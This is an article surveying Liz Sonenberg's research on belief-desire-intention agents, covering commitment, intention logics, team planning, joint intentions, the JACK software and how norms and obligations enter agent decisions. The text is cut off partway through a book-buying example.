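# Liz Sonenberg's research on belief-desire-intention agents and multi-agent teamwork

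## What a BDI agent is, and Sonenberg's work on the single agent

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that chooses what to do using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs represent the state of the world and may be false. Its desires represent preferred outcomes, some of which may be unachievable or conflict with one another. Its intentions are the plans or goals it has selected and committed to carrying out. These terms come from everyday talk about people, but in the program each one names a data structure that a designer can inspect. With a trained system such as a language model, an observer has to infer intentions from behaviour. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal definition of intention and used it to make such inferences.

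The BDI model dates from the late 1980s. According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, it underlies much of the research on architectures for autonomous agents over the following 30 years. Liz Sonenberg, an Australian computer scientist, has worked on BDI agents since the early 1990s, almost always with co-authors. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Liz Sonenberg* page lists a bachelor's degree and a doctorate from Monash University, an emeritus chair in Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems, and a 2020 Australasian award for distinguished research contribution. University leadership took up a good part of Sonenberg's career, including terms as head of the Department of Information Systems, dean of the Faculty of Science and pro vice-chancellor, according to Outside Opinion's *Professor Liz Sonenberg*. Since 2023, Sonenberg has chaired the group that advises the Australian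 government on research infrastructure, and in 2026 retired from full-time work.

### Melbourne in the 1990s

Much of the early work on BDI agents came from Melbourne, where Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff worked at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute. Georgeff and Amy Lansky had already built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first BDI programs. David Kinny ran experiments with Georgeff on how firmly an agent should hold to its plans, and later moved to the University of Melbourne. Gil Tidhar worked with Rao and Sonenberg on teams.

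Sonenberg's online publication list, *Recent Publications*, shows how closely the university and the institute worked together. Kinny, Rao, Sonenberg, Tidhar and two others wrote a 1994 paper on planned team activity. Georgeff co-wrote a 1995 paper on the list, and a study of team selection by Tidhar, Rao and Sonenberg first appeared as an institute technical report. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge in *BDI Agents* that public money supported the institute's research, partly through a federal programme of cooperative research centres.

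The group included both logicians and programmers, and the two kinds of work did not fit together well. Rao and Georgeff complained in that same 1995 paper that formal theories of rational agents and working implementations had developed in parallel "with little or no connection between them". Sonenberg's papers on the single agent include both theory and implementation.

### Bratman on intention

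Decision theory describes a rational agent as one that chooses the actions it believes to be the best means to its ends. People can also "settle in advance on more or less complex plans" and then let those plans guide what they do. The quoted phrase is the philosopher Michael Bratman's, and *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) takes it as a starting point.

Bratman argues that plans matter because a person or robot has limited time and computing power, and because others need to be able to rely on what it will do. An agent that reconsidered every possible action at every moment would never finish deliberating. An intention reduces this work by focusing the agent on how to carry it out and by ruling out conflicting options. A traveller who has decided to spend Friday in Sydney, for example, has to think about flights but can stop considering lunch in Melbourne that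 day.

This only helps if the intention persists. Bratman uses "stability" to mean an intention's rational resistance to reconsideration, and he stresses that people often show it without deliberating, out of habits about when to reconsider. But a habit will sometimes keep an agent to a plan that it would have dropped if it had reconsidered, which raises the question of why keeping to the plan is rational in such cases. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made a similar charge, "rule-worship", against people who follow a generally useful rule even where breaking it would do more good. Bratman's answer has two tiers. Good consequences justify the habits, and the habits justify particular cases of not reconsidering, within restrictions meant to avoid Smart's charge.

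### The standard loop

The procedure that turns this idea into a program came from PRS and a later system, dMARS, not from Sonenberg. *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), which she co-wrote with Dignum, Morley and others, describes the procedure clearly and then extends it with social norms.

The agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in memory, together with a queue of events that need a response. An event may come from outside, from a change in the agent's own beliefs, or from a running plan that has reached a subgoal. The agent also has a plan library, a stock of ready-made plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a condition of use, and a body of steps, which may be actions or further subgoals. Suppose that a hospital robot delivers medicine, and that its library holds three plans:

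| Plan | Trigger | Condition of use | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Request for medicine on the third floor | The lift is working | Drive to the lift, ride up, hand over the box |
| Ramp | Request for medicine on the third floor | The ramp is clear | Drive to the ramp, climb three floors, hand over the box |
| Recharge | Battery falls below a fifth | A charging point is free | Drive to the charging point, charge |

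A request comes in from the third floor. The loop then runs through these steps:

1. Select events. PRS and dMARS take a single event from the queue, here the request.
2. List the plan options. These are all the plans whose trigger matches the event and whose condition of use the agent believes to be true. The lift and the ramp both qualify.
3. Deliberate. The agent chooses between the options, using either plans about plans ("meta-plans") or, for speed, a strategy that the programmer has built in. If the strategy is to prefer the quicker route, the robot chooses the lift.
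4. Update the intentions. The lift plan becomes an intention.
5. Act. The robot carries out the next part of what it intends, and sets off for the lift.
6. Collect new events from outside.
7. Drop whatever has succeeded. Once a nurse has the box, the goal of delivering it disappears.
8. Drop whatever has become impossible, and start again from the top.

If the lift breaks down while the robot is on its way, and the robot learns of it, the last step removes the lift plan. The medicine still has to reach the ward, so the delivery goes back on the queue as an event, and this time the list of options contains only the ramp.

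The same loop can produce very different behaviour. An agent with long plans that rarely checks for changes is deliberate and single-minded, while one with short plans that checks constantly reacts to everything. The loop contains no rule for deciding which goals are urgent or important. Dignum and colleagues note that working systems decide this with numerical weights, utilities, preference orderings or further reasoning about the choice itself.

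### Too much commitment and too little

In this section, commitment means an agent's resistance to dropping an intention or goal, not a promise to others. If the hospital robot is so committed that it never reconsiders a plan before completing it, it will drive to a broken lift and wait there until somebody repairs it, even though the ramp is clear. With too little commitment, it reconsiders too often. If the trip takes ten one-minute moves and the robot spends a minute after each move comparing the two routes again, the trip takes twenty minutes, and if the lift was working throughout, the ten extra minutes were wasted. Worse, the robot may turn back towards the ramp each time the lift looks slightly busier, and never arrive.

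Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, precisely defined several policies between these extremes. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it believes success is no longer possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while the intended outcome is still one of its goals.

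How often an agent should reconsider its plans depends on how fast its world changes. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in the early 1990s on a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and the agent scores by reaching them before they vanish. Bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, did better when the grid changed slowly, but cautious agents, which reconsidered often, did better when it changed quickly. A designer therefore has to know something about the environment before setting an agent's level of commitment.

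### The logic of intention, and the dentist

As well as working on programs, the Melbourne researchers tried to state in formal logic how an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions should be related. Rao and Georgeff followed Bratman in giving intentions equal standing with beliefs and desires, whereas most philosophers had treated an intention as a compound of the two. They built their logic on possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things might be. In their version, each world is a tree with a single past and a branching future, where the branches represent the choices open to the agent.

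At any moment the agent has a set of worlds that fit its beliefs, a set that fit its goals and a set that fit its intentions. Three operators, written BEL, GOAL and INTEND, then work in the same way:

- BEL(φ) is true when φ is true in every belief world.
- GOAL(φ) is true when φ is true in every goal world.
- INTEND(φ) is true when φ is true in every intention world.

If the hospital robot does not know whether the lift is working, the lift works in some of its belief worlds and not in others. The ward is on the third floor in all of them, so the robot believes that, but it has no belief either way about the lift.

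The definitions are tidy, but they bring a problem with them. Logics of this sort normally obey the K axiom, which for goals reads:

(G(φ) ∧ G(φ→ψ)) → G(ψ)

In words, if an agent has φ as a goal, and also has it as a goal that φ implies ψ, then ψ is a goal too. A companion rule, necessitation, makes every logical truth a goal. Together they turn every logical consequence of a goal into another goal. Many BDI logics therefore put a belief in place of the second goal:

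(G(φ) ∧ B(φ→ψ)) → G(ψ)

This is still too strong. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg explained why in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (2002), using an example already familiar in the field. Suppose someone wants a tooth filled and believes that a filling always hurts. By the formula, that person has the goal of being in pain. The same difficulty arises for intentions, and researchers call it the side-effect problem.

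Rao and Georgeff had offered a way around this problem in 1991. They required every belief world to have a goal world that is a sub-world of it, meaning the same tree with some branches cut away. This keeps the agent from adopting goals it believes it cannot reach. But they did not require the converse, so a goal world need not be a sub-world of any belief world. In the dental example, the agent has one belief world, where fillings always hurt, and two goal worlds. The filling also hurts in the goal world cut from the belief world, but it can be painless in the other. Because the agent gets its filling in both goal worlds but suffers in only one, the filling is a goal and the pain is not.

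The solution works for side effects that the agent only believes will follow, but not for those that follow by logic alone. If φ logically implies ψ, then ψ is true in every possible world where φ is true, so choosing different worlds doesn't help. For example, an agent that intends to have its tooth filled must still intend that the tooth be filled or the moon be made of cheese.

Lawrence Cavedon, Lin Padgham, Rao and Sonenberg took up the problem in a 1995 conference paper, "Revisiting rationality for agents with intentions". They used an idea from the logician Veikko Rantala, who had allowed "impossible worlds" alongside the possible ones. The laws of logic can fail in an impossible world, so a statement may be true there while something that follows from it is not. If the filling is true in all of the agent's intention worlds but the unwanted consequence is missing from even one impossible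 world among them, the agent intends the filling but not the consequence.

Seven years later, in 2002, Dignum and colleagues wrote that the attempt had met "with limited success". Sonenberg was an author of both papers, so this was partly a self-assessment. The 2002 paper gives no reasons for it. One likely reason is a general weakness of using worlds where logic may fail. Such worlds also block inferences worth keeping, such as the step from intending to deliver two boxes to intending to deliver the first, and someone then has to add these back by hand. The 2002 paper returned to ordinary possible worlds and accepted necessitation as a rule that is unintuitive but does little harm.

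Desires were harder still. The authors pointed out that Rao and Georgeff's original report had immediately turned desires into goals, and that most later theories did much the same. A goal is a state that the agent has decided to pursue, and an agent's goals must be consistent. A further axiom, D, expresses this as G(φ)→¬G(¬φ). Desires can conflict, so D cannot hold for them in general.

Even desires that do not conflict cause trouble. K and necessitation imply that anyone who desires φ and desires ψ also desires both together. The authors' example was a researcher who wants to spend time with the family and wants to finish a paper, but does not want to do both at once. Their remedy was to describe desires as states, since it is reasonable to want both to have spent time with the family and to have finished the paper. But the remedy depends on what "have done" means. If it means "have just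 done", the two activities must still end together. If it means "have done at some time in the past", one weekend with the family satisfies the desire forever. They concluded that a precise version may need explicit reference to points or stretches of time.

None of this had much effect on how people built agents. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg acknowledged a well-recognised gap between BDI theory and the programs that adopt the model, and conceded that the theory had not guided new implementations in any obviously useful way. They still wanted to keep the logic because, they argued, any later addition to the model would be ad hoc without it.

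### A fixed plan library, and agents that add to it

A standard BDI agent reacts quickly to change, but only in ways its designer foresaw, because it chooses among existing plans and does not write new ones. If the lift is out of order and a bed is blocking the ramp, the hospital robot has no options, and it will have none the next time this happens.

From about 2005 Sonenberg worked on this with Budhitama Subagdja, Samin Karim, Iyad Rahwan and others. The fullest account is "Intentional Learning Agent Architecture", which Subagdja, Rahwan and Sonenberg published in 2009. Its central idea is to write the learning process as a set of plans. These plans are stored in the library with the others and run through the same loop, but they operate on the agent's mental states and on its other plans. A learning plan can monitor the progress of the agent's intentions and change the library while the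 agent is running.

The architecture builds new plans through a form of abduction, which is reasoning from an outcome to a hypothesis that would explain it. The hypothesis here is a candidate plan, and the agent tests it by acting. In the hospital, repeated failure of both routes would trigger a learning plan. The robot might then guess that calling a porter and handing over the box at the stairs will get the medicine to the ward. It would try this and, if the medicine arrived, store the sequence as an ordinary plan with a trigger and a condition of use. Because the learning strategy is itself a plan, a designer who knows the hospital can also specify what kinds of guesses are worth making, which narrows the search considerably. But somebody has to write the learning plans, so the architecture removes only part of the designer's burden.

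In the same year, Airiau, Padgham and colleagues (2009) addressed the same problem, that BDI agents cannot modify their behaviour when they fail often, with a smaller change. In *Enhancing the Adaptation of BDI Agents Using Learning Techniques*, their agents used past experience to improve the conditions under which they apply the plans they already have. Such a robot could learn that the lift tends to fail in the early morning and prefer the ramp then, but it could not come up with a new plan involving the porter.

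Sonenberg also tried other approaches to the same goal. In 2006 she published a paper with Ah-Hwee Tan and Karim on a hybrid of plan execution and reactive learning. Another paper from that year, written with Karim and Subagdja on plans as products of learning, won a best-paper award. In 2014 she published an article with Jens Pfau, Karim and Michael Kirley on turning an agent's recorded experience into plans.

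## How agents form a team and carry out a joint plan

A hospital robot can deliver medicine alone, but suppose pushing a patient's bed takes two. Each robot runs its own BDI loop, with its own beliefs and intentions, and nothing in either loop makes them start together or makes one stop when the other does. Matching plans would help, but they would not make the robots a team. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, illustrates the difference with an example from the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by obeying signs but have no common goal, whereas drivers in a convoy cooperate to reach one.

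Rao, Georgeff and Sonenberg tried to capture this difference in "Social Plans: A Preliminary Report", which they presented at a workshop in 1991 and published in 1992. They treated a team as a "social agent" that can have plans of its own. A relay race, for example, is one plan belonging to the team, and its body is a sequence of laps by individual runners. They then defined what it means for such a team to believe, want and intend something. If E(φ) means that everyone in the team believes φ, their definition of mutual belief amounts to:

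MB(φ) ≡ E(φ) ∧ E(MB(φ))

A team mutually believes φ when every member believes φ and believes that φ is mutually believed. This definition is recursive, so it expands into an endless series in which everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on. Similarly, a team has a joint goal when every member has the goal and the members mutually believe that it is their joint goal. Joint intentions follow the same pattern. The account allowed for plans that fail, but it did not specify what members should do after a failure or how they come to agree on a plan.

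### Planned Team Activity

In "Planned Team Activity" (1994), Kinny, Sonenberg, Magnus Ljungberg, Tidhar, Rao and Eric Werner introduce a language for joint plans, which divide their steps among the members of a team. They also explain how agents can organise a team with the right skills, and how that team can synchronise its actions as it carries out a joint plan. The group had issued a version as a technical report in 1992, and *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes how that version worked.

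Each agent has its own plan library, and a group's library contains only the plans that all its members have. A team also has skills, the basic actions it can perform. A single member can perform some of these, but others, such as pushing a bed, require members to act together. In the formalism, a single agent also counts as a team, so a step can be assigned to one agent or several in the same way.

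Because these skills are fixed, the system can work out which groups have the skills for which plans before any request arrives. When a request comes, a centrally controlled procedure uses this information to form a team, and the general joint plan becomes a "role plan", which assigns a team to each action. A role is a part in a plan that any suitably skilled agent or group can fill. Nguyen and Wobcke, in *A Flexible Framework for SharedPlans*, credit the 1994 paper with introducing roles into this style of team planning.

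The role plan also coordinates the members. It adds actions to those in the general plan so that, after each step, the whole group receives a message about whether that step succeeded or failed. A member whose turn comes next waits for the message and doesn't have to watch the others.

Suppose that three robots, Red, Blue and Green, have to take a bed to the X-ray room. The joint plan has two roles, a guide who opens doors and a pair of movers who push. Red and Green can each open doors, but Blue cannot. Blue can push a bed together with either of the others. There are therefore two ways to fill the roles, and the system picks Green as guide, with Red and Blue as movers. Their role plan looks like this:

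| Step | Who acts | Action | Message to the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Open the ward doors | Doors open, or failed |
| 2 | Red and Blue | Push the bed to the X-ray corridor | Bed in corridor, or failed |
| 3 | Green | Open the X-ray room | Room open, or failed |
| 4 | Red and Blue | Push the bed inside | Bed delivered, or failed |

Green opens the ward doors and reports that they are open, and the movers set off. Halfway along, Red's gripper jams. The movers report that step 2 has failed, so Green stops waiting for the bed. The team can now backtrack by choosing a different action or a different assignment of roles, if either is available. Here, the team can assign the roles differently, so Green takes over Red's end of the bed and Red, who can still open doors, becomes the guide.

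The bed reaches the corridor, but Red finds the X-ray room locked because the machine has broken down. Swapping roles again would not help, and the library has no other plan for getting an X-ray, so the joint goal is now infeasible. Red must tell Green and Blue this before leaving for another job, because otherwise they would stay in the corridor with the patient. Once they know, all three can drop the joint plan.

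The example also shows a weakness of treating skills as fixed. After the gripper jams, the skill list still includes Red and Blue as a pair that can push beds, so the next request could produce the same team and the same failure.

### Choosing a team when time is short

Agents can select a team from scratch when a task arrives by exchanging information about their abilities and current workload and comparing the possible groups. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents. If a hospital has twenty robots that can each work as a guide or a mover, there are 3,420 ways to choose one guide and two movers.

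In "Guided Team Selection" (1996), Tidhar, Rao and Sonenberg argued that this approach may be impractical where time is critical and agents have limited resources. They let the developer write recipes, called allocations, for selecting a team. An allocation specifies the abilities that the team needs and the constraints to check when the task arrives. One for the hospital might require a guide and two movers, all already on the patient's floor. If four robots are there, only twelve combinations remain.

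As with a plan library, the speed depends on the developer foreseeing what will matter. If the best mover is one floor up, this allocation will miss it. Nair and Tambe (2005) still called role allocation a critical challenge in building teams, and cited "Guided Team Selection" on it.

### Joint intentions

Levesque, Cohen and José Nunes had published a theory of joint intentions in 1990. It deals with what happens when one member of a team learns something the others don't know. Suppose again that Red finds the X-ray room locked. If a team had to keep its goal until all its members mutually believed it was impossible, Green and Blue would carry on, and Red would have no obligation to tell them. If the team dropped its goal whenever mutual belief lapsed, a robot could dissolve the team by pausing for a second, because the others would no longer be sure of its commitment.

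The theory avoids both outcomes by means of a "weak goal". A member has p as a weak goal in either of two situations. It may still be pursuing p in the ordinary way. Or it may have concluded privately that p is achieved, impossible or no longer needed, and have the new goal of making this mutually believed. A team then has a joint persistent goal to achieve p, for some reason q, under three conditions:

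1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they all want p to become true.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has p as at least a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

A joint intention is a commitment of this kind to doing something together. Commitment here means not dropping a goal easily, but the third condition adds something close to a promise that any member that gives up will tell the others.

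"Planned Team Activity" also makes communication part of joint intention, as Grosz and Kraus point out. Its role plans supply the messages, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes left unspecified. But the joint intentions theory covers discoveries unrelated to the step a member is performing. If Green heard on the radio that the patient no longer needed an X-ray, the theory would require Green to pass this on. A role plan's message reporting whether the doors had opened would not include it.

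### Were SharedPlans more general?

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed the other main theory of the period, SharedPlans, from earlier work by Grosz and Candace Sidner on dialogue. In this theory, a collaborative plan consists of individual intentions and mutual beliefs, without any special attitude of joint intention. The group must mutually believe in a recipe for the action, though the recipe may be incomplete. Each member must intend that the group perform the action and that the others succeed in their parts, and individuals or subgroups must have plans for those parts.

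Intending *that* something happen differs from intending *to* do it. In the main SharedPlans example, Kate and Dan cook dinner: Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Kate doesn't intend to make the lasagna, but she does intend that Dan succeed in making it. If she notices that they both need the same pan, that intention gives her a reason to tell him. Members may also leave a SharedPlan, and whether they tell the others depends on what else they intend, whereas under the joint intentions theory they must tell them.

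Grosz and Kraus call their account more general than that of "Sonenberg et al., 1992". Their reference is to Technical Report 26 of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, the early version of "Planned Team Activity", with the same six authors in a different order. They give several grounds:

- The Melbourne agents cannot start with a partial plan. Kate and Dan can agree on dinner before Kate has picked a recipe.
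- A group cannot assemble a new plan from pieces in different members' libraries, or hire an outsider for one of the steps.
- Skills don't depend on the time or the situation, whereas SharedPlans describe what an agent can do under particular constraints.
- The report's authors argued that they met Bratman's conditions for shared cooperative activity, one of which is a commitment to mutual support. Grosz and Kraus reply that the report does not discuss helping, and that members' separate plans fit together only as far as the designer has written this into the library.

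Grosz and Kraus are right that SharedPlans can describe situations that the 1992 formalism cannot. But they also acknowledge that the 1992 report contains a detailed algorithm for forming teams and a general way of synchronising them, and that they do not address synchronisation at all. They require a group to have procedures for choosing a recipe and deciding who does what, but do not supply those procedures. Their account is more general partly because it leaves these choices open.

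SharedPlans were the more general specification, but building a running team still required algorithms like the Melbourne group's. Later attempts to implement SharedPlans support this reading. Nguyen and Wobcke, who wrote a system called MIST for the purpose, complained that SharedPlans theory neglects the computational side of forming and executing a plan, and that practical systems, including the one in "Planned Team Activity" (1994), lack theoretical motivation. MIST's recipes contain roles, as the plans in that paper do. Nguyen and Wobcke also note that the processes in Grosz and Kraus's own later implementation resemble the algorithms of Kinny, Sonenberg and their co-authors.

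### The cost of mutual belief

All these theories rely on mutual belief, which agents normally reach by sending messages. Suppose that Green radios the movers that the doors are open. They now believe it, but Green doesn't know whether they heard. They can acknowledge the message, but then they don't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that if messages can get lost, no number of acknowledgements is enough to establish mutual belief. MIST avoids the problem by assuming that agents send only what they believe and that every message arrives within a known time.

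Even with reliable radios, a MIST team goes through five rounds of questions and answers before anybody moves. The leader asks the members to join, to propose recipes, to commit to the chosen one, to bid for roles and to confirm the assignment. Tambe objected in 1997 that theories of teamwork had not dealt with the overheads and risks of communication. He and David Pynadath later argued that agents that follow a theory requiring them to establish mutual belief regardless of these overheads and risks may act badly. For example, a helicopter pilot who breaks radio silence to confirm something the others can already see gains little and may give away the team's position.

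Sending too few messages can also cause a team to fail. Before developing a general model of teamwork, Tambe's group built simulated attack helicopters with hand-written coordination plans, which failed repeatedly in demonstrations in 1995 and 1996. In one case, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. According to Grosz and Kraus, Nicholas Jennings tested joint intentions on the management of an electricity network and found that agents wasted less work when they told the group about failures.

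Tambe's answer was STEAM, a general model of teamwork in about 300 rules that do not depend on the task. It is built from joint intentions, arranged in a hierarchy resembling a SharedPlan. Tambe used it for two helicopter teams and a team of simulated footballers. Its agents weigh the penalty for sending a message against the risk of failing to coordinate without it. In a simplified version of this calculation, a message carries a penalty of 1 and a breakdown in coordination a penalty of 20. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the others will go wrong without the message, the expected penalty for silence is 2, so the agent should send it. At 2 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 and the agent should stay silent.

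This is a good reply to the complaint about the burden of communication, but an agent that stays silent because the others probably know has not established mutual belief, so the team loses the guarantee that joint intentions theory was meant to provide. Someone also has to supply the risk estimates used in the calculation.

STEAM also monitors the team's performance and reassigns the tasks of members who fail. The role plans in "Planned Team Activity" would handle a scout that failed and reported it, but not one that crashed and couldn't send a message.

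Other designers also reduced the number of messages. In MIST, an agent reports a result only to those whose own steps depend on it, whereas under the Melbourne role plans it broadcasts the result to everyone. Skubch, Wagner and colleagues went further with ALICA, in which each agent predicts what its team-mates will decide and acts on the prediction without first establishing a joint intention.

### What a team knows

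*On team knowledge and common knowledge* (Tidhar, Sonenberg and Rao, 1998) presents a logic that ascribes knowledge directly to a team. Teams in this logic are entities in their own right and can have sub-teams, and an agent is a team with no sub-teams. Separate axioms state how a team's knowledge relates to what its sub-teams know. Most other accounts build a group's knowledge out of what its members know. An example is the standard definition of common knowledge by Halpern and Moses, which is the counterpart of mutual belief for things that are known, and therefore true.

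A team can then know more than its sub-teams do. For example, a hospital's team of transport robots might have a log of every lift that is out of service. A designer could treat the log as the team's knowledge even if no robot has read all of it. For a fact that every robot must know, the designer could add an axiom: if the team knows φ, then each member knows φ and knows that the team knows it. Applying the axiom repeatedly gives a series in which everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

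Tidhar and colleagues generalised the standard definition of common knowledge. They also saw a practical benefit, because a developer can specify a team from the top down, starting with what the whole team knows, or from the bottom up. But the logic does not transmit information, so if the robots need to act on the log, someone still has to design the messages that deliver it.

### Team programming in JACK

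Some of this work reached commercial software. JACK, from the Melbourne company Agent Oriented Software, is a Java-based system for building BDI agents. Hodgson, Rönnquist and Busetta (1999) described an extension of JACK for teams in *Specification of Coordinated Agent Behavior (The SimpleTeam Approach)*. They cited Tambe's STEAM paper and a 1997 paper on team plans by Cavedon, Rao, Sonenberg and Tidhar for principles of specifying teams.

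SimpleTeam lets a programmer describe joint activity from the point of view of the whole team. A team plan might send one platoon to the left flank and another to the right, and have both attack the centre once they are in position. The plan refers to members by role, and any agent or sub-team that can handle a role's tasks may fill that role. For steps that run in parallel, the programmer chooses whether all must succeed or one is enough.

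A program called a team instance coordinates the team's members. It assigns goals, collects results and handles failures, so the members do not have to negotiate with each other. The designers centralized coordination to avoid the complexity of fully distributed control. They mostly left team formation, the subject of "Guided Team Selection", to the programmer.

Hodgson and colleagues also left mutual belief out of SimpleTeam. Its "team knowledge" is a shared store of information that members can query by sending messages. They cited the 1998 paper by Tidhar, Sonenberg and Rao only to say that team knowledge does not implement mutual beliefs, and they listed mutual beliefs and goals as future work.

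The later product, JACK Teams, gives a team explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, like those of an individual agent. Nguyen and Wobcke trace it to a 1993 report by Tidhar on "team-oriented programming". The phrase also spread to the United States, where Cavedon worked with Tambe's group on extending STEAM into a more general framework. In *Toward Team-Oriented Programming*, Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues intended this framework for agents built by different organisations. Sonenberg's connection to JACK is through co-authors such as Tidhar and through papers that JACK's developers cited. AOS Group still documented JACK Teams in 2022, when its *JACK Teams Manual* described it as a tool for applications that involve coordinated activity among teams of agents.

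## How obligations and norms enter an agent's decisions

The standard BDI loop has no special place for obligations or norms. Sonenberg worked on adding them from the late 1990s, first with Cavedon on social commitments and then with Frank Dignum, a computer scientist in the Netherlands. An obligation is a duty owed to a particular agent, with a penalty for breaking it. In 2002, Dignum and colleagues gave examples that included promises, contracts and a robot's duty to warn its team-mates when it gives up on a joint goal. A norm is a standard of behaviour in a group, which benefits the group and carries no direct penalty.

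### Starting work at nine

In 2000, Dignum and colleagues illustrated what makes something a norm with an organisation where everyone starts work at nine. If people arrive then only because they have just taken their children to school, the nine o'clock start is a fact about them. If they regard it as the standard, it is a norm, and they come at nine in the school holidays too. The norm makes meetings easier to plan. Someone who always turns up at ten pays no fine but may slowly lose status, and colleagues may stop considering that person's preferences when they arrange meetings. If many people start coming at eight, the norm changes.

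The nine o'clock start becomes an obligation when the organisation makes it a rule with a punishment, such as docking an hour's pay for being late more than three times. A purely self-interested employee would weigh the expected punishment against the inconvenience of obeying. Facing a one-in-four chance of a $40 fine, for example, they would come late whenever the extra sleep was worth more than $10 to them. Sonenberg and her co-authors thought this left out a common motive, because a decent society also has a norm that people should meet their obligations. An employee who rejects that norm may still come on time to avoid the fine.

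To express these ideas in logic, they used a system by Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan that ranks possible worlds from better to worse. All duties in it are conditional. N(p | q) means that by the norms of some society, p should hold when q does, and O(p | q) means that one agent owes it to another that p should hold when q does. Each is true under two conditions:

- Worlds with both q and p rank above worlds with q but not p.
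- In the best worlds where q holds, p holds too.

For norms, the ranking reflects the benefit to society. For obligations, it reflects the punishment for violating them, and each pair of agents has a separate ranking. An agent can therefore have an obligation to Bob to make p true and an obligation to Chris to make p false without making the logic inconsistent, but it cannot have both obligations to Bob.

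Dignum and colleagues wanted agents to decide whether to obey a norm. An academic who has promised to make a phone call during the weekly seminar, for instance, has to choose between an obligation and a norm. They therefore rejected a filter that removes every goal that breaks a norm, since the agent would then obey whenever it could. They also gave two reasons not to build norms into an agent's plans, although doing so would be simpler. Circumstances change and make norms obsolete, and agents may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms.

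They also objected to agents that put a fixed numerical value on obeying each norm. Such an agent cannot easily treat a norm differently as circumstances change. For example, an agent should normally obey a norm against deleting files, but not when a file contains a virus.

### Al, Bob and Chris

The paper's main example is Al, a software agent that gathers information for others in an organisation. Al owes one task to Bob, its boss, and another to Chris, a co-worker. When the condition of an obligation becomes true, the modified loop puts a "deontic event" (an event concerning a duty) on Al's queue. Al's plan library contains plans for responding to such events, but these plans need not fulfil the obligation. In another of the paper's examples, an unscrupulous agent escapes a burdensome obligation by leaving the country.

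Suppose both tasks fall due at once and Al can do only one. If Al takes both events from the queue together, it can do Bob's task, Chris's task, or neither. The organisation ranks duties to a boss above duties to a co-worker, so a socially responsible Al does Bob's task.

A further norm might require an agent to tell anyone it is going to let down. This norm depends on Al's own intentions, so Al has no duty to tell Chris until it has decided against doing Chris's task. In the standard loop, Al would make that decision on one pass and discover the duty on the next, which may be too late. If Al cannot reach Chris, and silence will make Al look unreliable, it might have been better to do Chris's task. Al would then have to accept the damage to its reputation or undo its commitment.

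The modified loop therefore has an extra step between selecting events and listing options. In this step, the agent adds "potential deontic events", which represent duties that would arise if it made certain choices. Each option is now a set of plans to adopt together, and Al has eight of them:

| What Al does | Whom Al could tell | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Chris, or nobody | 2 |
| Chris's task | Bob, or nobody | 2 |
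| Neither task | Both, only Bob, only Chris, or nobody | 4 |

With nothing else to consider, a socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris. But suppose Chris is under severe personal stress and the organisation has a norm of meeting obligations to people in that position. In the paper, neither this norm nor the boss's priority objectively outranks the other, so Al may do Bob's task and tell Chris, or do Chris's task and tell Bob.

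Al's choice then depends on what they call its "personality", meaning how it ranks duties that society has left unranked. A "legalistic" agent puts obligations above norms, so it would help Bob. A "social conformist" puts norms first and would help Chris. They also suggest adding the agent's own aims as a further ranking, which allows for "selfish" agents and "indolent" ones that want to do as little as possible.

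The extra step solves the timing problem but makes the number of options grow quickly. An agent that owed ten people a task each, and could do only one, would have 11 options without the duty to tell and 6,144 with it. The paper reports no implementation, assumes that norms are fixed in advance, and states that it does not offer a complete solution to conflicts between duties.

### From duties to goals

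In this loop, a duty can lead directly to an intention, because the event triggers a plan that the agent may adopt without having to decide which goals it is pursuing. In *Motivational attitudes of agents*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002) criticized even the leading BDI theories for lacking a complete account of how goals and intentions are connected.

In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, the same three authors proposed "B-DOING" agents, named after beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals. These agents make decisions in two stages:

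1. The agent weighs its desires, obligations and norms in the light of its beliefs, and adopts a consistent set of goals.
2. It works out how to achieve those goals and forms intentions.

Keeping the stages separate lets us trace a goal to its source. An obligation to someone can give an agent a goal it does not desire. The agent's existing goals also affect the first stage. If it is strongly committed to them, meaning that it resists dropping them, a new goal has to be much better to replace an old one. A goal can also lose its purpose, as when someone trying to earn money wins the lottery.

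Obligations, norms and desires each give the agent a ranking of possible outcomes. The ranking from desires is based on what the agent wants. The agent has to combine the three rankings before it can choose a goal.

### One book from three sellers

The test case is a software agent that must buy a book as cheaply as possible. Amazon lists the book at $40. The agent bids $35 in an eBay auction and promises to buy through a broker called El Cheapo if the broker finds a copy for under $30. The agent's owner then says that the book must arrive by Monday, so the agent orders from Amazon. At that moment the eBay bid wins, and El Cheapo reports a copy for $28 at a shop near the owner's home.

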